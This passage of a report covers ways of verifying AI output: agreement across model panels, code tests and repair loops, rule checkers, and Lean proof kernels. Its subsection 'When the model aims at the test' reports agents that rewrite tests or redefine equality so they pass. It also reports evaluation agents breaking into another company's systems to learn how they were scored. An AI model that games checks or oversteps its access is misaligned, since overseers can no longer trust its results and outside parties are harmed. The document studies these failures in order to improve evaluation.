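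| Graduate science (GPQA), multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6 | 100 | 0 |

The correlations between pairs of models are not enough to calculate β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three miss the first question, and a different model misses each of the other questions. In another case, all three get the first question right, and a different pair misses each of the other questions. In both cases, every model misses half the questions and every pair has a correlation of zero, but all three miss the same question 25% of the time in the first case and never in the second. On MATH-500, a standard statistical method based on pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems, less than half the observed rate.

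The gap between the best model's accuracy and the share of questions that at least one model gets right is also hard to exploit, because it requires knowing which model to trust on each question. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen trained a program to choose a model for each question. It reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for always using the best model. GPT-5-mini, asked to make the same choice, picked the best overall model every time.

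### Agreement between separate solutions

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the strongest case for using several models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Four panel models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or each other's work. Liu selected the candidate whose final answer matched the most panel answers. For comparison, Liu applied self-consistency to the 12 candidates and had one model score each of them.

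| Accuracy (%) | Problems | Self-consistency | One model scores candidates | Panel agreement | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
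| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

The first five sets are maths problems, and MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects with up to ten options per question. Panel agreement did best on all seven sets, although its lead over self-consistency on GPQA could be due to chance. The 20-point lead on AIME 2024, a school maths competition, is a difference of six problems.

These results conflict less with the other panel studies than they seem to. Kohli and Manrique et al. each compared a panel with its best member, whereas Liu compared it with repeated samples of Qwen3-235B, which was not the strongest member on every task. A majority vote of the four models scored 70% on AIME 2024, but removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised the score to 77%. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the best member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

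Liu also compared groups of different models with repeated samples of the same models, keeping average accuracy equal. The groups of different models led by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but by no more than 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA, and sometimes not at all. The benefit of diversity alone can therefore depend heavily on the problems.

### The chance that a whole panel is wrong together

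Comparing the panel's answers cannot reveal an error if all the models give the same wrong answer. Liu calls the rate at which this happens the shared-error floor. It is lower than Chen's β, which also includes questions that all the models get wrong but with differing answers.

Liu's formula for the floor uses four quantities: the number of models M, their average accuracy a, the average correlation ρ between their errors, and the shared-misconception rate s, which is the chance that a wrong model gives the most common wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1,

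floor = sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

The product of the factors in brackets is the chance that all M models are wrong. These factors are based on the assumption that problems vary in difficulty, so if one model fails, the next is more likely to fail too. The factor sᴹ is the chance that the wrong models all give the same common wrong answer.

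For three models with an accuracy of 0.7 and a shared-misconception rate of 0.5, a correlation of 0.1 gives k = 9, and the chance that all three are wrong is 2.7/9 × 3.7/10 × 4.7/11, or 4.7%. Multiplying by 0.5³ gives a floor of about 0.6%. At a correlation of 0.5, k = 1, all three are wrong 15.0% of the time, and the floor is 1.9%. If the shared-misconception rate were 0.8, both floors would be about four times as high.

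The four-model panel's measured floor was zero on both AIME sets, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. One reason for the difference is the form of the answers. A mistake in a maths problem can produce almost any number, so two models that are wrong will rarely give the same answer. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so models that err for unrelated reasons may still pick the same one. For questions with several common wrong answers, Liu replaces sᴹ with a sum with one term for each. The predicted floors then differed from the measured ones by 0.9 percentage points on average.

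Multiple choice can also make shared failure look rarer. When Chen removed the options from 79 GPQA questions, the share that every model got wrong rose from about zero to 12.7%. With options, at least one model in a large group is more likely to guess right, but the models that answer incorrectly are also more likely to agree.

Another reason is that science questions often depend on conventions and learned associations. Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which the whole panel agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but in a different format, and the other four came from a shared assumption. In one case, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. Models also share errors in maths, where the measured floor on OlympiadBench was 4.0%, higher than on GPQA.

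The MMLU-Pro floor is especially uncertain. Liu's panel scored only 45.8% by majority vote, but Chen measured Claude Sonnet 4.6, a member of that panel, at 85.0% on 200 questions from the same benchmark. The way Liu posed or graded the questions may have lowered the scores, and some of the shared errors may be right answers that the grader missed.

### Making errors differ

Developers can choose models by how differently they write instead of by who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' replies to everyday prompts by compressing pairs of replies together and measuring how much they shrank, since replies with similar structure shrink more. Groups of five models chosen for low similarity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. The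 method needs no answer key, but the researchers have not yet tested it on agents that use tools.

A developer can also change how a model checks a solution. Saldivar and Slivinski built a system that rewrites the solution as a series of small steps, each justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Model judges then decide whether each step's justification accounts for everything that changed in that step. An assumption that might go unnoticed in ordinary prose should appear as a change with no justification.

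Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tested this on answers to 185 expert-level questions; 30 of the answers were wrong. The system accepted 105 answers. The researchers compared these with the 105 answers that Claude Opus rated highest and the 105 that GPT-5.5 rated highest, with both models judging each answer as a whole. In each of the three sets, 91% to 93% of the answers were correct.

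The methods made only some of the same errors. Theoria and Claude Opus together accepted 14 of the 30 wrong answers, but only two of these were accepted by both. Two methods that each accepted eight wrong answers at random would also share about two, so these errors look independent. Theoria and the GPT-5.5 judge shared four of the 11 wrong answers that at least one of them accepted, as did the two ordinary judges. The numbers are small, but they suggest that changing the format can reduce shared errors at least as much as changing the model. Accepting an answer only when both Theoria and Claude Opus approved it raised accuracy to 96%, but left only 77 accepted answers.

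A second experiment isolates the effect of the format by using GPT-5.5 as the checker in both cases. Across 95 proofs with one planted error each, GPT-5.5 caught 90 errors with the step-by-step format and 79 with ordinary judging. Most of the difference came from unstated assumptions, of which it caught 29 of 32 with the step-by-step format and 20 with ordinary judging. With either method, it caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors, which are just as visible in prose.

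The same idea applies to formal specifications. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that wrong specifications shared the same mistake less often when models wrote them in two different formal languages. Changing the format does not supply missing knowledge, but using a different model may help. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the planted factual errors, while a fresh session of Claude found 48%.

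### When cross-model verification helps

Cross-model verification is most useful under the following conditions:

- **The models are about equally accurate.** Across 455 groups of three models, Chen found that a majority vote on hard questions scored 10 points below the group's best member on average, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples of the best one by an average of 2.7 points.
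- **The user does not know which model is best.** In the Colombian law test, the majority's 84.3% was well above the models' average of 74.6%. Voting would have helped someone who had to pick a model blindly, but not someone who could have picked Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- **Each model answers before seeing the others' work.** Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had teams of small models estimate unknown quantities. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. Agreement after a debate can therefore look much more convincing than it should.
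- **Wrong answers have room to differ.** When all four of Liu's models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.
- **The required level of agreement reflects the cost of errors.** If a false acceptance costs more than a false alarm, a developer should require more approvals. Choosing the threshold in this way reduced Li and Hai's measure of expected loss by 13% compared with a simple majority, and allowing for correlated errors increased the reduction to 16%.
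- **Someone measures shared errors on the task itself.** Liu estimates that a few hundred problems with known answers are enough. Without an answer key, a developer can use Gorbett and colleagues' method of asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This gives only a minimum, because models that reject the true claim and accept the false one are wrong without contradicting themselves.

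## What running code and tests reveal, and what they miss

Running code is strong evidence because a model's mistake about what the code does can't change the output. If a model writes code to compute a median but the code computes the mean, running it will return the mean. A second model with similar training can make the same mistake as the first when it reads the code.

Running a program shows only what it does. To judge whether it is correct, someone also has to specify what it should do, usually by supplying the right output for a given input. Most of the weaknesses of testing come from these expected outputs.

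### What a run returns

If code breaks the rules of the programming language, the compiler reports an error and usually its line number. A program that starts may crash with an exception that names the failed operation, or it may exceed a time or memory limit. If it finishes, a test can compare its output with the expected one. Type checkers and similar tools read code without running it and catch a narrower range of faults.

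A compile error or a crash nearly always means there is a real fault in the code, although a missing library can also cause either. A program that finishes without an error message may still be wrong, and only comparing its output with the correct output will show that.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) introduced an early version of the repair loop. The model writes a program, runs it, explains the code in plain language, and uses the results and the explanation to revise. This improved accuracy by up to 12% on two sets of problems that came with tests, and by 2–3% on Spider, a set of database questions without tests. The tasks also differ, so tests may not explain the whole difference.

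*Looping Is Not Reliability* compares tests with a model's own verdict more directly, using 900 recorded attempts to repair short programs. When the loop accepted the first version the model declared finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. When the program also had to pass the tests the model could see, only 2.4% were wrong. The share of attempts that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%, because the model got another try after a rejection. The attempts covered only 30 problems, so these rates are rough.

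### A repair in three attempts

In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) had four models revise their programs for up to ten rounds, using results from LeetCode, a website of programming problems with hidden tests. When a program gave a wrong output, the model received the input, the expected output and the actual output.

One programming problem is to find the lowest cost of making all the numbers in a list equal by raising them. Raising one number by 1 has one cost, and raising two different numbers by 1 at the same time has another. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a program that tried a few promising target values and chose the one with the lowest cost. It passed 98.3% of the tests but failed on the list 55, 52, 29, 11, where raising one number cost 18 and raising two together cost 2. The program returned 122, the cost of raising every number to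 63, but the correct answer was 118, the cost of raising every number to 62.

The second version also tried the number just below its estimate, which fixed that case and raised the pass rate to 99.1%. But it failed on the list 60, 19, 53, 31, 57, where a single step costs 60 and a pair of steps costs 2. The program chose to raise every number to 61, which takes 85 steps. Doing 84 of them in pairs costs 84, but the last step costs 60, for a total of 144. Raising every number to 62 takes 90 steps, all in pairs, and costs only 90. Judging by the published code, the first version would have tried 62, so fixing the earlier case broke this one. The third version tried the numbers on both sides of the estimate and passed every test.

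Each failed test gave the model a concrete counterexample. A timeout is less helpful. On another problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs in a row that were too slow. The feedback was to make the algorithm faster, but it didn't identify the cause, which was a loop that repeated work at every step.

Zhang and Kothari ran this experiment on the 32 of 450 problems that the models had failed most often. The table shows how often the next version passed more tests than the one before, with Python and Java results combined. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini are not.

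| Result of the run | Reasoning models, next version better | Other models, next version better |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | 10 of 11 | 5 of 6 |
| Crash | 24 of 30 | 4 of 16 |
| Wrong output | 163 of 292 (56%) | 244 of 892 (27%) |
| Too slow | 25 of 111 (23%) | 21 of 119 (18%) |
| Too much memory | 3 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

The measure favours compile errors because a program that does not compile passes no tests, and almost any working program improves on that. A program that already passes 98% of tests has little room to improve. But about 95% of the failures were wrong outputs or slow programs, and in most of those cases the next version was no better.

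The gains can still be large over several rounds. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 32 problems in a single attempt, but reached 68.8% within ten attempts in a preliminary run. Zhang and Kothari did not compare this with ten fresh attempts without feedback. Fresh attempts of this kind had produced much of the gain in Stechly and colleagues' puzzles.

### Thin tests pass wrong programs

LeetCode has hundreds of tests for many of its problems, but most programs have far fewer. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval's short programming problems about 80 times as many tests, and some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

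Real software has the same problem. SWE-bench is a benchmark of bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and the benchmark runs the project's existing tests and the ones the developers added when they fixed the bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found patches that passed all the developers' tests but were still wrong. Of the patches that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because they made additional changes to the program's behaviour. Developers write tests for the bug they are fixing and can hardly anticipate everything else a model might change.

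*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in these tests: some never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. To fix the first, the system traces which code the correct patch affects and writes tests that exercise it. To fix the second, it writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes further tests to catch them.

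*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of such studies, reports that the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%. If all those rejections were justified, about one in five patches accepted by the old tests was wrong.

The false acceptance rate would be even higher. Suppose 750 of 1,000 patches pass and a fifth of those are wrong. If all 250 patches that fail are wrong too, then 150 of the 400 wrong patches passed, or 37.5%.

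Some of the rejections may have been wrong, because stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Before the main evaluation, SWE-ABS inspected all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that engineers had checked by hand. In 53 of them, some of the new tests required details specific to the developers' own patch. SWE-ABS corrected or removed those tests, but the count of 2,184 still depends on the remaining tests being right.

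### Faulty tests reject right programs

SWE-bench Verified already had unfair tests before anyone strengthened it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a review of 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138.

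In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced one way of writing the solution. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a solution that uses any other name fails before the tests check its behavior. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't part of the task. In one case, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

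OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed, and the unaudited tasks may include more.

A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail. Passing such a task is stronger evidence of what the model saw in training than of its ability to repair code.

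SWE-bench hides its tests from the model, but in a repair loop the model sees the failure. A narrow test may then do little harm, because if the error message shows that `get_annotation` is missing, the model can add it. A test with a wrong expected output is more harmful, because the model can pass it only by breaking a correct program.

### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Even thorough tests leave out much of what maintainers consider before they merge a change into their project. They may want the change to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and include tests that would catch future bugs.

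Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades models on whether the code works and on other criteria. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who each spent over 40 hours per task and wrote the criteria for projects they maintain. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. One type of criterion concerns thoroughness. If the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the model should fix both. A test of only the reported bug would pass even if the model missed the other one.

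When Cognition launched the benchmark in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the figure that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These are average scores, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and no change can score more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable's changes must have met all the blocking criteria.

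The scores don't show how much tests miss, because the criteria include functional correctness, and ordinary tests would have caught some of the failures. The evidence from an earlier version is more relevant. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that its mixture of tests, written criteria and other checks had an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommends in place of SWE-bench Verified. This is Cognition's own comparison of its product with a rival.

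Human approval is also imperfect. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Reviewers often found subtle problems in the merged version, and in one case an automated audit found a security hole.

### Tests that a model writes for itself

A user who asks for a new program often has no tests for it, but the model can write some. Running them still shows accurately what the program does, but the expected outputs now come from the model, which brings back the weakness of self-evaluation. The model can make the same mistake in both the program and the test, such as confusing the median with the mean, or it can write a wrong expected output that makes a correct program fail.

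Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, tried to determine which of a model's expected outputs to trust, without access to the right answers. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model writes ten simple programs for the same problem. These may be slow, for example because they try every possibility, but such programs are easier to get right.
2. The system generates hundreds of random inputs that fit the problem's rules and runs all ten programs on them.
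3. A statistical method estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement.
4. If the best program's score is at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected outputs for new tests. Otherwise, the loop uses only the public tests that come with the problem.

The third step uses the Dawid–Skene model, which statisticians developed to combine labels from people of unknown reliability. The model estimates which answers are right based on how reliable each source seems, then uses those answers to re-estimate each source's reliability, and repeats.

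Dong and colleagues show why this can beat a simple vote. Suppose a coupon is valid for orders of at least 25 dollars and at least three items. Three programs apply the rule correctly, two require more than 25 dollars, and two require more than three items. The correct answer wins five to two for an order of 25 dollars and five items, and for an order of 40 dollars and three items. For an order of 25 dollars and three items, all four faulty programs reject the coupon and win the vote four to three. But the three correct programs agree with each other on every order, while the two kinds of faulty program disagree with each other on some, and the model uses that pattern to rate the correct programs as more reliable.

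ExeCRE was tested with GPT-5.2 on 182 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It was compared with ConTested, in which the model writes and repairs its own tests, and TextGrad, in which the model criticises the program in words. Feedback is misleading here if it prompts a revision of a program that is already correct.

| Method | Problems solved (%) | Problems with misleading feedback (of 182) |
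|---|---|---|
| First program, no revision | 62.7 | – |
| ConTested | 55.6 | 104.6 |
| TextGrad | 69.9 | 113.2 |
| ExeCRE | 72.8 | 14.0 |

The figures are averages over five runs. GPT-5.2 did worse with ConTested than it did without revising its programs at all. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ConTested because its original version relied on a stronger model or a person to repair the tests.

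ExeCRE gave misleading feedback on 88% fewer problems than TextGrad, but its solve rate was only 2.9 percentage points higher. Evidently, GPT-5.2 usually kept correct programs correct despite needless criticism.

GPT-5.2 may have been trained on some of the problems, since they appeared before its training data ended. Two older models could not have been trained on them, and for these models the number of problems with misleading feedback also fell compared with TextGrad, from 50.4 to 7.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 30.0 to 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

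ExeCRE reduces the dependence on the model's beliefs but cannot remove it. With GPT-5.2, 11.5% of the programs it adopted as references were wrong, and with Llama 3.1 8B about half were. Dong and colleagues found no clear sign that the method fails when the wrong programs all behave alike, but every problem they checked had at least one correct program among the ten the model wrote. If the model misreads a problem the same way all ten times, the programs' outputs will agree and ExeCRE will adopt a wrong program as its reference.

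### Results from an earlier version

A correct test result can still mislead if the program has changed since the test ran. This can easily happen in a long session, where old error messages stay in the model's context.

*Looping Is Not Reliability* describes a program that should shift each letter of a text by four places. The first version shifted by 12, and a small Qwen model corrected this. The researchers then showed the model the old failure report as if it described the corrected program. The model changed the shift back to 12 in all five trials, even though the inputs and expected outputs in the report were accurate.

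The same experiment covered 27 problems with five trials each, always starting from a correct program. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, broke 4 of 135 programs when given a current report and 34 when given an outdated one. Part of this increase came from having more text to read, because the model broke 17 when given a neutral passage of the same length. Once adjusted for the number of comparisons, the difference between the outdated report and the neutral passage could be due to chance.

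The remedy is to store a fingerprint of the code with each test result and ignore results that don't match the current version. The researchers tested this together with two other safeguards: a new version had to pass further tests before replacing the old one, and the system kept a copy of the last version that had passed. With all three, the smaller Qwen model broke none of 135 correct programs, compared with 13 without them, but it also repaired fewer wrong programs, 93 instead of 100. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

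### When the model aims at the test

A model can pass a test without writing a correct program, either by editing the test or by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs. Passing a test is evidence that the program is correct only if the model hasn't used such a workaround.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they contradicted the written task. No program that follows the instructions can pass these tests, so the pass rate directly measures cheating. Some agents passed by rewriting the tests. Others redefined what "equal" meant inside the program, so that the comparison with the expected output succeeded whatever the program returned. The wording of the instructions, the agent's access to the tests and the use of a feedback loop all affected how often agents cheated.

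An ordinary test with a wrong expected output creates the same conflict by accident. Ideally, the model would report the contradiction, but a loop that stops only when every test passes gives it no reason to.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into another company's systems, and the independent evaluator METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

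Developers can limit some of this by controlling what the model can access. FrontierCode scores any run zero if it consults a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Developers can also hide some tests from the model and use them only to decide whether to accept the program. In the 900 repair attempts in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, none of the programs accepted by both the model and the hidden tests were wrong, compared with 2.4% for the visible tests. However, the hidden tests came from the same collection as the final grading tests, and with only 30 problems, the true error rate could be as high as 9.5%.

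## What rule checks and proof checkers guarantee

A test suite checks a program on the inputs someone chose. A computer can also check a program, or any other document, against a fixed rule without running it. These checks can be more reliable than any test suite or reviewer, but only for determining whether the rule was followed.

### Soundness and completeness

A sound check never accepts an answer that breaks its rule, so its false acceptance rate relative to that rule is zero. A complete check never rejects an answer that follows the rule, so its false alarm rate is zero.

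Suppose a user wants a program that sorts lists, and the rule is that the output must be in ascending order. A checker compares each number in the output with the next one. It is sound and complete because it accepts every list that is in order and rejects every list that isn't. But for the input 3, 1, 2, it accepts 7, 8, 9 as well as the correct output, 1, 2, 3. It also accepts an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

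Adding a rule that the output must contain exactly the same numbers as the input closes this gap. Each input then has only one output that satisfies both rules. A very slow program would still pass, because neither rule limits running time.

### Checks on documents, code and plans

Format checks and word counts are usually sound and complete, apart from disputes over the rule, such as whether "well-known" is one word or two. However, they test only some of the ways an output can be wrong. A format check on a bibliography can confirm that every entry has an author, a title and a year, but it can't detect an invented reference that has all three.

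Linters search code for suspicious or forbidden patterns, such as a variable that the program never uses. Type checkers look for operations on the wrong kind of value, such as adding a number to a word. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever produce a given kind of error when run. A checker that always gives a verdict must therefore be unsound, passing some faulty programs, or incomplete, rejecting some harmless ones. Many type checkers, for example, reject a program that adds a number to a word even in a branch that can never run. TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, is deliberately designed to accept some faulty programs for convenience.

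A plan validator works from a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. It applies the plan's actions in order and rejects the plan if a condition fails or the goal is not met at the end. Stechly and colleagues used a sound verifier of this kind in their planning experiments. But if the list omits that a robot arm can lift only two kilograms, the validator will accept a plan in which the arm lifts five.

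Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, measured how often models break coding rules and how often a simple checker misjudges whether they did. In 247 runs, models designed a program, wrote it and audited it. Each task had six constraints, such as a framework to use or a library to avoid. A script then searched the code for patterns to check whether it met each constraint, much as a linter would.

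The script initially reported 73 violations, but 26 of them (36%) were false alarms. Among other mistakes, it had flagged words in comments and confused variable names with module names. Still, it wrongly flagged only about 1.8% of the roughly 1,435 cases in which the models had kept their constraints. Its false acceptance rate is less certain because the audit covered only 30 of the checks that had passed.

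After corrections, 47 violations remained, and 46 of them involved constraints that went against the models' habits. Models broke 9.3% of these constraints and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. In two web-design tasks, they kept styling pages in a forbidden way in 36 of 42 runs. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus had to fetch web pages without Python's `urllib` library. All nine programs made the network connection by other means but still used part of `urllib` to process the web address.

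Tang also found a small number of cases in which a model stated a constraint correctly in its plan and then broke it in the code. Asking a model to audit the result seemed to be no remedy when judged against the script's original count of 73 violations. That count put compliance at 95.0%, while the auditor put it at 96.3%. When the two disagreed, the auditor was more lenient in 29 cases and stricter in 11. The corrected count gives 96.8% compliance, so the auditor may not have been too lenient overall.

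The better argument for an external check is that a model's code may not follow its plan. A correct plan shows that the model understood a constraint, such as a ban on a library, but compliance has to be checked in the code. A short script can do this by searching for the banned library.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a language for writing programs, mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. A proof that 3 is odd only needs to supply k = 1. The checker calculates 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3, and accepts the proof. If the proof supplied k = 2, the checker would get 5 and reject it.

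Each step in a proof must follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result by a fixed rule of logic. A small program called the kernel checks every step. A correct kernel rejects any step that does not follow, whether the model guessed, made a mistake or tried to cheat, so people who rely on the theorem do not have to trust the proof's author. They still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the wording of the theorem.

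A proof can also cover infinitely many cases, which no test suite can do. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved it correct. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the original fits within the chosen size limit. The theorem does not guarantee that the compressed version is smaller, so a program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it.

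### A proof of 73,000 lines

In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n table, both are sums of n! products, but about half of the determinant's products have a minus sign.

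As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, those minus signs make an enormous difference. They allow shortcuts that compute the determinant in a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a polynomial in n, such as n³ or n⁴. VP is the class of problems of this kind with such a shortcut, and VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about

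2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

operations, where c is a positive constant. In the second form, the exponent keeps growing with n, so the total eventually exceeds any polynomial.

An internal Claude model found the claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP, wrote a 70-page paper and produced a Lean version with 324 files and about 73,000 lines (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). No mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic published it. OpenAI published its own proof later the same day, also with a Lean version.

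The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson accepted the result the next day, although he admitted to understanding little of the technique so far. Experts usually have to follow a proof before they accept it, but in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), he wrote that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (Lowengrub, 2026), published five days later, explains the main ideas.

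A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose the Lean definition of a circuit, the sequence of operations that computes a quantity, accidentally allowed additions but not multiplications. No such circuit could compute even ad + bc, so the theorem would be true and almost trivial to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, but the proof would not settle Valiant's conjecture.

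### Bugs in the proof checker

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple procedure always reaches 1. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a kernel that another programmer had written independently in a different language.

De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug let the same false expression through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and the false proof passed Nanoda only because Kumar used a week-old version. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of receiving the report.

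In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed, and compared using one to towing a spare car that breaks down too. But within days, a search with an OpenAI security model had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence that a second kernel helps, although the errors came from a deliberate search rather than from proofs people were relying on.

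*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel with a proof of its own consistency. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. Bugs could remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Lean's developers also translated it into Rust, whose tools are unlikely to have the same bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by con-leche's creator, recounts how mathematicians used the kernel to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner had not seen any AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

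A false proof would now have to get past several kernels with different bugs. But extra kernels don't catch a wrong statement, because they all check the proof against that same statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind the site's mathematical claims. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

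### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so the theorem is false if it is written for all natural numbers, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

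People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed. A theorem's name doesn't guarantee that the statement matches it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`.

Xena Project also examined the large collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so these are not errors on its part, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have concluded that Lean had checked the main theorem.

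Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the person who wrote the Xena Project post had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved, since most mistakes in them would probably have made it false.

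With software, developers can sometimes test the formal version against a real program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Before anyone tried to prove anything about a function, the system ran the translation and the original on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. Agents had completed 4,071 functions by November, and the proofs had led to 418 bug reports. This kind of test requires an existing program, so it can't be used when a user asks for a new one.

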